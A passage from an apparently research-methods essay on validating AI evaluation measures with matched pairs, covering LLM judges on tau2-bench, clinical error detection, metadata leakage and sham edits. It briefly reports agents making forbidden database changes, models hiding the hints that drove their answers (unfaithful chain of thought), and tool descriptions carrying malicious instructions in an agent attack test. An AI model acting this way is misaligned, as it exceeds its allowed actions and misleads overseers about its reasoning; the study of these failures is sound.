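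One reply was that Wu and colleagues had steered with the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, found that features that respond to a concept in the input often have little effect on the output. They kept only features with a strong effect on the output. In the larger model, the autoencoders then scored 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in another, up from 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. Better selection explains only part of the rise, because their run without selection already scored 0.293 and 0.387. Prompting had scored about 1.07 on the concepts for both layers.

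In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the features with tags from Stack Exchange forums and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums the autoencoders came close to LoRA, a low-compute method of retraining a model, but did worse than prompting. These results aren't directly comparable with AxBench's, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching features and labels, and prompting also improved with their simpler labels.

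AxBench therefore probably understated how well the autoencoders can steer, but prompting still outperformed them in both replies. The dispute also shows why a low $c$ is weak evidence by itself. Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to find features that *detect* a concept, but this was a poor way to find features that *produce* it.

### Scoring the same customer-service agents in four ways

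Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared several measures of the same agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a company's database. A written policy sets out which changes are allowed. Im ran 90 airline and retail tasks with two agent models, four combinations of safeguards and three repetitions, which made 2,160 episodes, and scored every episode in four ways:

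- *Native scoring* compares the final database and the required actions with the benchmark's answer key.
- A *judge*, in this case the small model GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the agent's database calls and returns pass or fail.
- A second version of the judge also reads the policy.
- A *trace check* compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred, without using a language model.

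When the judge graded the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed native scoring, so it was too lenient, at least by the benchmark's own standard.

To find out which measure was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing any automatic score. They confirmed 11 forbidden changes, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy didn't allow it, and the judge passed all 11.

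The judge may have missed information only because its input was shortened. Each database result was cut to 600 characters and long conversations were trimmed, with 57 of the 120 exceeding the limit. Im therefore repeated the grading with complete conversations, with and without the policy, and with two stronger models. In the table below, agreement means agreement with the human labels on whether the agent handled the task correctly, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

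| Measure | Agreement | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.604 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0.615 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 0.615 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0.580 | 0 | 40 |
| Trace check | 0.766 | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0.818 | 0 | 9 |

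Giving the small judge complete conversations instead of trimmed ones changed its agreement by at most 0.02, so trimming wasn't the main problem. The choice of model mattered much more: replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 82% of the gap to the trace check. The trace check still led by 0.029, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.140 lead for the trace check to a 0.082 lead for the judge. Testing only the small judge would have greatly overestimated what the trace check adds.

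The policy hardly affected the weaker models, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct. Adding examples of correct and incorrect episodes to the prompt might have corrected this, but Im did not vary the prompt's wording, so we don't know how well a tuned judge would have done.

The trace check's perfect record on forbidden changes follows from how Im defined them. An episode counted as a forbidden change if the agent made a change that the task didn't call for and the annotators considered its decision wrong. The trace check flags every change that the task didn't call for, so it was bound to catch all 11. A better test is the 53 episodes in which the annotators found any fault with the decision to change or not change the database. The trace check caught 24 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34,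 though Sol also failed more of the correct episodes than the trace check did.

The trace check also used the answer key to determine whether the task called for a change, and no judge had this information. Im acknowledges this and warns against ranking measures with access to different information on a single leaderboard. The obvious next experiment is to tell the judge whether the task called for a change. If the judge then stops passing forbidden changes, the trace check's advantage on them came from access to the answer key.

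Im's data also show why trivial rules belong on the list of comparators. A rule that always answers "compliant" scored 0.688 for agreement with the human labels on whether the agent had complied with the policy, while the four measures in the main experiment scored between 0.595 and 0.672. The annotators also found compliance difficult to judge. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.306, even after they had clarified the criterion.

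### When a restriction is fair

The comparator does not always need full access, because measures often have to work with limited information. A restriction is fair if the comparator would face the same one in real use. For example, a company that runs a customer-service agent has no answer key for each new request, so a study of judges for that purpose can withhold the key. But the company does have its own policy and the complete conversations, so withholding those would be artificial.

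It is less clear whether the company would know that a request calls for a database change. Im suggests that the company could specify this in advance for each type of request. That might work for simple requests, but the airline policy allows some cancellations and forbids others, so knowing that a customer wants to cancel isn't enough to tell whether the database should change. If the company can supply this information, the judge should have it too; otherwise, the trace check won't work in practice either.

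The same rule helps in judging the comparison with prompting in AxBench. The comparison is fair for someone who wants to control what a model writes, since they can always write a prompt, although Jørgensen and Hansen say it can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. It's less relevant to someone who wants to know whether an autoencoder's features correspond to real concepts inside the model. Researchers should therefore write down the intended use before the test, because afterwards it's easy to find one that makes the result look good.

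### What may enter the comparator

The other objection is the earlier one that a comparator with enough information will make any candidate redundant. If we rearrange the earlier formula linking task success $s$, error rate $e$ and recovery $r$, we get

$$r = 1 - \frac{1-s}{e}.$$

A comparator that includes both success and error rate therefore reproduces the recovery score exactly. If the researchers counted errors only to calculate recovery, the error rate is part of the candidate measure, and including it in the comparator removes what they want to test. Statisticians call this mistake *over-adjustment*. But if developers had already been recording error rates for years, they could work out the recovery score themselves, and the test should show that it adds nothing.

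A reasonable rule is that a measure may enter the comparator if people could obtain it without the candidate's test, labels or definition. Under this rule, a judge may read the same logs as the recovery score uses, as long as it rates what it usually rates, such as how well the agent did the job. If researchers instead tell it to count errors and repairs, they have rebuilt the recovery score. Its success would show that a language model can calculate the score, which may save money, but it would not show whether older measures already contained the information.

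Someone who proposes a new version of an old benchmark should include the old version in the comparison, since that is the measure the new one is most likely to duplicate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one version of each benchmark because predicting one version from another would have been trivial. That suited their study of what different benchmarks have in common.

When a new measure has close relatives, researchers can report how well it is predicted both with and without them. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the predictors included the other three. This is the right test of whether that benchmark adds anything to the existing set, but it can't show whether the four together measure something that academic benchmarks miss. Zhu notes that withholding all four at once would be a sharper test, but didn't run it. If the recovery score came with a planning score, and existing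 measures could predict recovery only when combined with the planning score, the pair would contain something new, but there would be little reason to publish both.

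## Finding or building the pairs

Once researchers have a comparator, they need pairs to test the candidate on. They can search existing systems for two with equal scores, make two versions of one system that differ by a single change, or edit an output or record so that two copies differ in one fact.

Editing gives a pair of *test items*, while the other two methods give a pair of *systems*, like the two agents with 80% success. For example, two copies of one agent's log could be identical except that a bug is fixed in only one of them. Scoring both copies shows whether the bug changes the measure's score, but not whether any two agents differ in this way.

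| Source | Kind of pair | What it can show | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing systems | Systems | The difference occurs among systems that people use | The systems also differ in many other ways |
| One system, one change | Systems | The candidate responds to the change and the comparator doesn't | The change has side effects |
| Edited records | Test items | A measure, or a model, responds to one fact | The edit alters more than that fact |

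### Clinical notes that differ by one sentence

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) used pairs of clinical notes to compare 15 language models. The notes came from four test sets and were in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each note with a medical error had a counterpart from the same clinical scenario without the error, usually differing by one sentence. The models read one note at a time and classified it as containing an error or not. Each model was run on each test set with two prompts and two ways of sampling answers, for a total of 240 runs.

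A common score for such tasks is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged notes that really contain an error) and recall (the share of erroneous notes that the model flags). F1 reached 0.80 in some runs and was moderate in many others. Zhang and Beheshti also calculated the *both-correct rate*, the share of pairs in which a model flags the erroneous note and clears the correct one. Flipping a coin for each note would score 25%. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that, and the best averaged 28.0%.

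A model can get a respectable F1 by flagging almost every note. If half the notes contain errors, a model that flags them all has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, but it never gets both notes in a pair right. On one of the English sets, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

A both-correct rate below 25% doesn't mean that a model is worse than a coin at telling the notes apart. Let $b$ be the share of pairs with both verdicts right, $w$ the share with both wrong, $p$ the share in which the model flags both notes, and $n$ the share in which it flags neither. Recall is $b+p$, and specificity, the share of correct notes that the model clears, is $b+n$. Since the four shares add up to 1,

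$$\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1 = b - w.$$

Coin flips would give 25% for both $b$ and $w$. On the other English set, the model Gemma 3-27B had a $b$ of 9.9%, and its published recall and specificity imply a $w$ of about 2.9%, so it was right about both notes more than three times as often as it was wrong about both. Its $b$ was low because it gave the two notes the same verdict in about 87% of pairs.

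The same equation shows that F1 was a weak measure to compare against. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, equals $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(b-w)$. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 across the runs, so it already showed that most models were close to chance. The both-correct rate adds only information about how often a model gives both notes the same verdict, which is much less than it appears to add to F1.

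The models were mostly small by current standards, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini on one set, and it got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, so the failure probably doesn't extend to all newer systems.

### Existing systems with equal scores

To find pairs, researchers collect systems' comparator scores from the same test version, prompts and settings, and list every pair whose scores differ by no more than the equivalence margin. They then gather independent evidence about the construct for those pairs before looking at scores on the candidate measure.

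Researchers can sometimes find pairs in public data without running the models again. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MEDEC*, for example, records whether each of 13 models judged each of 597 clinical notes correctly. Researchers can use a table like this to match models on accuracy and compare their results note by note.

Zhang and Beheshti's results contain a ready-made pair. In one run on the 597 notes, MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3-4B had nearly the same F1, at 0.690 and 0.689. MedGemma flagged 84% of the erroneous notes and 65% of the correct ones, while Gemma flagged nearly 100% of the erroneous notes and 98% of the correct ones, so MedGemma was better at telling them apart. Balanced accuracy also distinguishes the models, at 0.596 for MedGemma and 0.511 for Gemma, so they no longer match if the comparator includes it.

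Averages can also make two models look matched when they aren't. Across all their runs, Qwen 3-8B had a mean recall of 56.4% and a mean specificity of 49.4%, and UltraMedical 8B had 43.4% and 65.0%. If a model's verdicts on the two notes were independent, its both-correct rate would be its recall times its specificity, or about 28% for each model. The models look like an excellent matched pair because these expected rates are about the same, while their actual rates were 12.1% and 20.0%.

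But Qwen's averages combine very different results. It flagged about 14% of the 597 notes under a cautious prompt and about 85% under a neutral one. If we multiply recall by specificity within each run on those notes and then average the products, Qwen's expected rate is 14.5% and UltraMedical's is 24.5%. Most of the difference was already present in the older measures, but averaging had hidden it. Researchers should therefore match systems prompt by prompt.

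Existing systems usually differ in many ways besides the construct. MedGemma 27B has medical training and far more parameters than Gemma 3-4B, and either could explain a difference in their scores. On Scale AI's *clinicare bench*, which tests agents that investigate hospital records, Gemini-3.1-Pro was among the leaders on raw accuracy but fell below all but one of the Claude and Codex systems after the scorers removed answers that relied on shortcuts. The systems also used different *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, so the drop may reflect the harness as well as the model. Many pairs with different confounders help because no single confounder can then explain every result.

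### Checking the difference without the candidate

The independent evidence for a matched pair can't come from the candidate measure, or the test would be circular. Suppose researchers pick two agents because their recovery scores differ, then report that the recovery score distinguishes them. That result was certain before they ran the test, so it is no evidence that the score measures recovery.

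Data that provides an independent check on one candidate measure can be circular for another. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compared two models with similar accuracy on a test of medical hallucinations, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct. Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer on about 60% of the questions when only the structure of the prompt changed, and it was far less stable than Llama3-8B-Instruct. A count of changed answers is a good check on a candidate that estimates stability from a model's stated confidence. If the candidate is itself a count of changed answers, the researchers need other evidence, such as people's judgements of how consistent the models are in real conversations.

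A check can also rely on the same component as the candidate measure without anyone noticing. If one language model scores the agents' recovery and also labels which agent recovers better, its mistakes will appear in both the scores and the labels. Planted bugs avoid this problem if ordinary software tests determine which ones each agent fixed.

### Models that differ only by a random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provide some of the cleanest early evidence that equally accurate models can behave differently. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may still differ on *stress tests*, which change the inputs in ways that matter in practice.

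Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict which copies would do best on the altered ones.

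D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether chance could explain such differences. On photographs with unusual settings and viewpoints, the copies differed more than they would have if errors had been distributed randomly among them (p = 0.002), but on ordinary photographs they didn't (p = 0.203). Ten models for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. Results were less clear for ten models that classify skin conditions. Their accuracy varied more than sampling noise would suggest on one skin type (p = 0.03) but not on another (p = 0.29), and D'Amour and colleagues treat both figures as exploratory.

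Later work on language models suggests that changing the seed often makes less difference. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models assign to the next piece of text. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones did not. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models from three seeds and tested their grammar in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, but a tenth of the gaps exceeded 0.160.

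Tests of next-word probabilities and grammar are more like ordinary tests than like stress tests such as pixelated photographs, so large models with different seeds may still behave differently on stress tests. Nobody knows in advance which construct a new seed will affect, if any, so researchers who want a difference in a particular construct usually have to create it themselves.

### One system with one change

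To build a pair, researchers make two copies of a system and change one thing in one of them, such as its prompt, its tools or its fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The other copy should get a harmless version of the same treatment, such as equally long fine-tuning on unrelated text. The researchers then measure the comparator again on both copies, check the construct independently, and run the candidate last.

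A single change can't always produce a matched pair. Suppose an agent makes errors on 40% of jobs and repairs half of them, which gives 80% task success. Removing its tool for running tests might halve its repairs, but success would fall to 70%. Bringing it back to 80% requires a second change, such as more detailed instructions that reduce the errors. The researchers should therefore test all four combinations of the two changes, shown here with invented numbers.

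| Version | Jobs with an error | Errors repaired | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tool, ordinary instructions | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| No test tool, ordinary instructions | 40% | 25% | 70% |
| Test tool, detailed instructions | 27% | 50% | 87% |
| No test tool, detailed instructions | 27% | 25% | 80% |

The top and bottom rows are the matched pair. The middle rows show the effect of each change alone. A sound recovery score should be 0.50 for both versions with the tool and 0.25 for both without it. If detailed instructions alone raise the score but the number of planted bugs repaired stays the same, the score is responding to something other than recovery.

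The main danger is that an intervention also changes the comparator score. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) studied models compressed by storing their parameters with fewer bits to save memory. The same 4-bit compression lowered three models' scores on GSM8K, the word-problem benchmark, by between about 2 and 5 percentage points, but lowered a Mistral model's score by 18. An intervention that keeps one model's comparator score nearly fixed can ruin the match in another, so researchers need to measure the score again after intervening.

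Compression has also produced many single-change pairs. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) credits Dutta and colleagues with showing that a compressed model can keep its accuracy while many of its answers change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) analysed 1,707 evaluations of compressed models. In 145 of them, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of those 145, at least 7.2% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, on a test with 198 questions, 34 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

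*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) explains why this can happen. Let $p_{10}$ be the share of questions that only the original model answers correctly and $p_{01}$ the share that only the compressed model does. The difference in accuracy is $p_{10}-p_{01}$, while the share of questions that exactly one model answers correctly is $p_{10}+p_{01}$. Equal accuracy makes the difference zero but doesn't determine the sum, which can be as high as 40% for two models with 80% accuracy.

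Changed answers show that accuracy doesn't determine a model's individual answers, but they don't show that compression altered a particular construct, such as reasoning. Some of the changes may also be noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures this noise by rerunning the uncompressed model with the items in different orders and batches and counting how many answers change. The same control works for other single-change pairs. If two runs of an unchanged agent differ as much as the original and modified versions do, the intervention may have had no effect.

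### Records with one fact changed

To make a pair by editing, researchers take a record whose correct interpretation they know, change one fact, and give the original and the edited version to the measure separately. They include the original because a measure that flags every record would catch every planted error. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) sets the standard that the two texts differ in exactly one fact. If the tone, length or other details also change, nobody can tell which change caused a different response.

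The pilot used a student-style report on making adipic acid from cyclohexene and hydrogen peroxide. Lavinda wrote a correct report and five versions that each had an intended error, such as giving the cyclohexene as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. In July 2026, each report went to ChatGPT in a fresh conversation. The first message neutrally asked it to evaluate the results, the second said a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and the third asked it to check the data line by line. ChatGPT found three of the five errors after the first message and all five after the second. For the correct report, it kept the right yield but raised some speculative doubts.

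Three of the five versions broke the one-fact rule, as Lavinda acknowledges. The report with the wrong melting point also called the product pure. The report with too little peroxide changed the volume and added a description of the amount that didn't match it. A third replaced a description of the infrared spectrum with an incorrect interpretation. ChatGPT caught the melting-point error, but we can't tell whether it would have done so without the word "pure". Lavinda also ran each report only once and coded the responses knowing which version each came from, so the counts illustrate the method but don't estimate how often ChatGPT finds errors.

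The pilot's check of the errors is stronger because it relies on chemistry and arithmetic rather than ChatGPT's answers. For example, anyone can calculate that the peroxide in one faulty report could produce at most about 0.82 grams of adipic acid, but the report listed 2.20 grams.

The report with the wrong unit shows why researchers need to define the construct before they build the pair. ChatGPT first accepted the 2.75 litres and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%. After the second message, it recognized the mistake but kept that figure, although the correct yield was about 55.5%. This response would pass on a measure of noticing errors but fail on a measure of repairing them.

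Researchers can also recover edited pairs from existing data. One of Zhang and Beheshti's sets didn't come with its notes paired, so they matched notes by shared words and found partners for 286 of 311 erroneous notes. Notes with similar wording probably have a common origin, but they may differ in more than the error. In the Japanese set, 190 erroneous notes shared 105 correct ones, so a model that misjudged one correct note could fail several pairs.

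### Whether built cases resemble natural ones

Critics can object that built pairs are unnatural. An agent that has lost its test tool may fail differently from one that is bad at noticing mistakes, and a candidate measure could detect one kind of failure and miss the other. Edits may also leave traces that reveal which copy was edited.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) provide evidence for this objection in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, and it is unfaithful if it did not produce the answer. Human annotators had labelled 1,303 examples from four models, but only 221 of the unfaithful ones came from the two models whose internal activity the researchers could examine, so they used two methods to build more.

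To build the pairs, researchers gave a model the correct answer to a maths problem and told it to write a justification. They also had the same model solve problems by itself and kept only the correct solutions. Both kinds of text ended with the right answer, and the researchers removed the instruction before analysing them. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could distinguish the two kinds in all seven models tested.

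The messier way began with problems that a model had got wrong. The researchers asked again with a hint such as "I think the answer is B", and kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. These cases came from different problems than the genuine solutions, and superficial features of the text partly distinguished them from those solutions. Many of the original errors were also due to chance, since a model solved 59% of these problems on another try without the hint.

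The researchers then trained probes on the built cases and tested them on the human-labelled ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the tidy cases had an average AUC of 0.431 on reasoning that led to wrong answers and 0.557 on reasoning that led to right ones, neither reliably better than chance. Probes trained on the hint cases reached 0.616 on wrong answers, which was statistically significant, and 0.555 on right answers, which was not. A probe given only the questions did not transfer, so problem difficulty probably doesn't explain the result.

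An AUC of 0.616 is still modest, and the pattern was less clear for Qwen-2.5-7B. For that model, neither kind of maths case transferred to the human labels, but hint cases built from logic questions did. For Llama, the logic cases didn't transfer. The study therefore shows that clean construction doesn't guarantee realistic cases, but it doesn't show that messy construction produces them. It also concerns pairs of records, and nobody knows how far its findings apply to pairs of systems.

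Natural cases have faults too. Angdembay and colleagues compared the codes in the human-labelled data with the stored answers and found that the documentation had reversed the codes for correct and incorrect answers. Anyone who trusted the documentation would have attributed the results for correct answers to incorrect ones.

Built pairs give researchers control and found pairs are more realistic, so it is reasonable to use both. Researchers can start with built pairs, where they know what they changed, to learn whether the candidate measure responds to the construct. They should then settle its formula, prompts and thresholds before trying it on found pairs. If the measure works only on built pairs, it may be detecting traces of how they were built, or the natural differences may be too small for it to detect. If it works only on found pairs, and an independent check confirms that the built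 pairs differ in the construct, it may be tracking a confounder such as model size.

Angdembay and colleagues made one such comparison using an existing measure of faithfulness, which deletes steps from the reasoning and records how much the answer's probability changes. The measure tended to rate unfaithful reasoning as more faithful than genuine reasoning, both on the human-labelled cases (AUC 0.349) and on the hint cases (0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen). The fault is more credible because it appeared in both sources. But the way the researchers built the hint set favoured this result, because its genuine solutions came from problems the models could already solve, where deleting a step should matter little.

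Researchers can also make built pairs more natural by choosing changes that happen in ordinary use. A user might well suggest an answer to a chatbot, but would rarely give it the solution and ask for a justification. For the recovery score, removing the test tool or shortening the time limit is more realistic than telling an agent not to fix its errors. The found pairs should come from agents that developers already use.

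## Keeping clues to the answer out of the pairs

Traces of editing are one form of *metadata leakage*, in which a judge can find the right answer from clues such as a model's name, the length of its response or a date, without measuring the construct. Suppose researchers give a judge the logs of two coding agents and ask which is better at repairing its own errors. If the logs include the models' names, the judge could use them to pick the right agent without assessing any repairs.

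| Clue | How it could reveal the better agent |
|---|---|
| System name | The judge recognizes the newer model and prefers it |
| Response length | The agent that repairs more errors writes a longer log |
| Formatting | Only the better agent lists its fixes as bullet points |
| Dates | The better agents' logs all come from later months |
| File order | The researchers always save the better agent's log first |
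| Tool logs | Only the better agent has a tool for running tests |
| Traces of editing | The log with a deleted repair skips from step 14 to step 16 |
| Inherited labels | The researchers label every agent without the test tool "worse" and never check |

Leaked clues make the candidate look better than it is, as does artificial blindness, which withholds information from the comparator. Matched pairs are especially vulnerable to leakage because they are chosen so that the comparator scores both agents the same, and even a weak clue can then put the candidate ahead. If a clue points to the right agent in 80% of pairs, a candidate whose scores depend only on that clue has a 68% chance of ranking at least eight of ten pairs correctly, compared with about 5% for random scores.

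### Tests for training data that worked without the model

A well-documented case concerns *membership inference*, the task of working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. To test a method, researchers need both members (texts from the training data) and non-members. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. But articles from different years also differ in their dates and wording.

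*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how much these clues matter by testing "blind" methods that don't use the model, such as looking for dates, counting words and picking out rare words. The word-counting method identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members, according to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The best published method did far worse.

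*CheckMIABench* avoids the problem by splitting a model's training texts at a point in the training order. Developers shuffle the texts before training, so those before and after that point come from the same distribution. A copy of the model saved at that point has been trained on only the earlier texts. With this split, four blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published methods had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 across five model sizes, none significantly above chance. The methods' earlier success on date-based benchmarks was probably due more to how the texts were chosen than to anything in the models.

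Training data may still be detectable after the clues are removed, even if existing methods fail. *CheckMIABench* cites Hayes and colleagues, who detected training texts with a method that trains many reference models and needs far more computation. *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* (Gomez, 2026) studied a model that links images and text. Published methods fell to an AUC of about 0.51 once members and non-members came from the same distribution, but a new method based on the model's gradients did better.

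The problem also persisted after the 2024 paper. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked newer text and image benchmarks and found that members and non-members still differed greatly in most of them. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) aligns the two groups on three characteristics and also provides a deliberately misaligned version. Comparing a method's results on the two versions shows how much the method gains from the clues. Researchers could make the same comparison with matched pairs by keeping a set that contains clues alongside the clean one.

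### Blinding the scorer and the labellers

The simplest control is to remove names, dates and anything else that identifies a system before scoring. Researchers can replace file names with random codes, put all logs in one format and delete remarks in which a model names itself. They should also hide whether each job succeeded, because knowing the outcome can change how a judge rates the steps that led to it. They can still compare the measure with an agent's release date, since the date's contribution is visible when it is used separately.

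The order of the two items can also influence a judge. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare 1,200 pairs of anonymous research proposals in both orders. In 250 pairs, the judge either changed its preference or called at least one comparison a tie. The team also found that 65 of the comparisons meant to be reversed were still in the original order, and reran them. If a candidate scores one log at a time, researchers should separate the two members of each pair and mix them with logs from other pairs, so that the scorer can't compare the two and spot the edited one.

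Leakage can also affect the labels that researchers treat as correct. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found this fault in their own earlier test of tool-using agents. In some runs, the tool descriptions contained malicious instructions, and the scoring software could record a successful attack only in those runs. An agent that did what the user had authorized could therefore get a harmless label in one run and an attack label in another. When Ahmed and Abbas scored behaviour alone, 58 supposed attacks or attempted attacks were authorized and harmless. They check for this fault by changing only the metadata and keeping the behaviour fixed. If the label changes, it depends on something other than behaviour.

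Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, relied on blinded human labels instead. They wanted to know whether language-model judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. One model edited sentences, for example by removing a hedge such as "may", and another checked the edits. Three people read all 478 pairs along with the evidence, and they, not the models, decided which sentence claimed too much.

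The labellers saw the two sentences in random order, without knowing which was the original, what kind of edit the researchers had requested or which models had worked on it. Chen and colleagues mixed harmless edits with edits that should change the verdict, because anyone who could tell the two groups apart could guess the answers. Labellers also had to quote the words that went too far, so that others could examine their disagreements.

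On average, two labellers agreed on 85.2% of pairs. The majority confirmed the intended answer for 246 of the 288 edits meant to make a claim go too far. If the researchers had taken the labels from the editing instructions, the other 42 pairs would have had labels that the majority didn't support.

Chen and colleagues also designed a stricter version in which people label one sentence at a time, with sentences from all pairs shuffled together. They haven't run it yet, so they haven't measured how much inherited labels inflate a judge's apparent accuracy.

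### Sham edits

A measure's score may change because an edit left awkward wording rather than because it changed the meaning. To test for this, researchers make a *sham edit*, which rewrites the same passage in the same style but keeps its meaning. A sound measure's score should change after the real edit but not after the sham.

*What Proves You Wrong* applied this test to 20 cases. The researchers damaged one of three parts of a proposal: its grounding in earlier papers, its choice of metric, or its statement of what result would refute the idea. A judge then compared the original with the subtly damaged version and with a sham version, in both orders. The sham-adjusted preference is

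$$P(\text{original wins} \mid \text{real edit}) - P(\text{original wins} \mid \text{sham edit}).$$

The adjusted preference is 0 if the judge prefers the original equally often in both comparisons. For each part of the proposal, the judge declared all 40 comparisons with a sham to be ties, so the second term was 0. The adjusted preference was 0.550 for grounding, 0.775 for the metric and 0.537 for the refuting result. The average was 0.621 (95% confidence interval 0.567 to 0.679).

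This is good evidence that the judge noticed the damage, but the edits weren't perfect. Two validators agreed on what a real edit had damaged in only 65.6% of cases. In another check, validators offered a guess about which version contained the edit in only 14 of 362 responses, but 13 of them were right. The shams may also have been slighter than the real edits, which would help to explain 120 ties in a row. Comparing the damaged version directly with the sham would be a harder test, because both would contain traces of editing.

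Good shams are difficult to write. Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, but it added phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which sound like filler but assert something new. In 67.4% of a first batch of 46 pairs, a majority of labellers thought one sentence claimed too much. Better instructions didn't help, but an automatic filter for such phrases reduced the share to 10.9%. The labellers still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes the claim, so the researchers excluded both kinds of lengthening edit.

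A measure whose result never changes will pass every sham test, so researchers also need to report how it responds to real edits. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, seven judges kept their verdicts after an average of 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered.

### A classifier that sees only the clues

To check for remaining clues, researchers can train a classifier on the metadata alone. For the recovery score, the classifier would use features such as log length, file order and the number of tool calls to predict which agent repairs more errors. If no clues remain, it should do no better than chance on new pairs. All pairs involving the same agent must stay together in either the training or the test data, because otherwise the classifier may learn to recognize the agent. Researchers should also train the classifier on randomly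 shuffled labels. If it still beats chance, the procedure is faulty.

In the previous section, the agents built with a test tool repaired a larger share of their errors than those built without one, so a classifier that counted test runs would pick the better agent every time. To remove this clue, researchers would need to add pairs in which both agents have the tool but one repairs fewer of its errors for another reason, such as a shorter time limit.

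A result near chance is reassuring only if there are enough pairs. With 20 test pairs, the standard error of the classifier's accuracy is about 11 percentage points, so a classifier with a true accuracy of 65% could well score 50%. *CheckMIABench* tested its blind classifiers on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, which gave a standard error of about 0.013 for the AUC, but few studies of matched systems will have that much data.

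Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on public datasets that researchers use to validate judges. Each item in these datasets is a pair of answers with a label showing which is better. Their classifiers used surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters.

| Set of paired answers | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
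| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| A set with labels inherited from production | 99.6% |

A judge that agrees with 67% of MT-Bench's labels therefore does no better than a classifier that reads only surface features.

Trying to remove a clue can create a new one. RewardBench's designers tried to keep preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones, so that a bias towards long answers wouldn't help. As a result, picking the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. In membership inference, the MIMIR benchmark removed non-members that overlapped with the training data, which made the remaining non-members differ from the members in another way. On some versions, a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.86. Researchers should therefore rerun the metadata classifier after every correction. RM-Bench, which did best in the table, includes every pair in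 three styles, so style is a poor guide to the right answer.

The classifier should also be given the items in the same form as the candidate measure. Suppose the better agent's log is always 20 lines longer than its partner's, but logs vary from 100 to 5,000 lines. A classifier that reads one log at a time would barely beat chance, while one that compares both logs would always be right. Chen and colleagues argue that testing answers one at a time made the public sets seem to contain fewer clues than they did. Their figures only partly support this. On the same chance-corrected scale, the paired classifiers did better than the single-answer ones on two of the four public sets and worse on the other two.

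### Swapping the evidence

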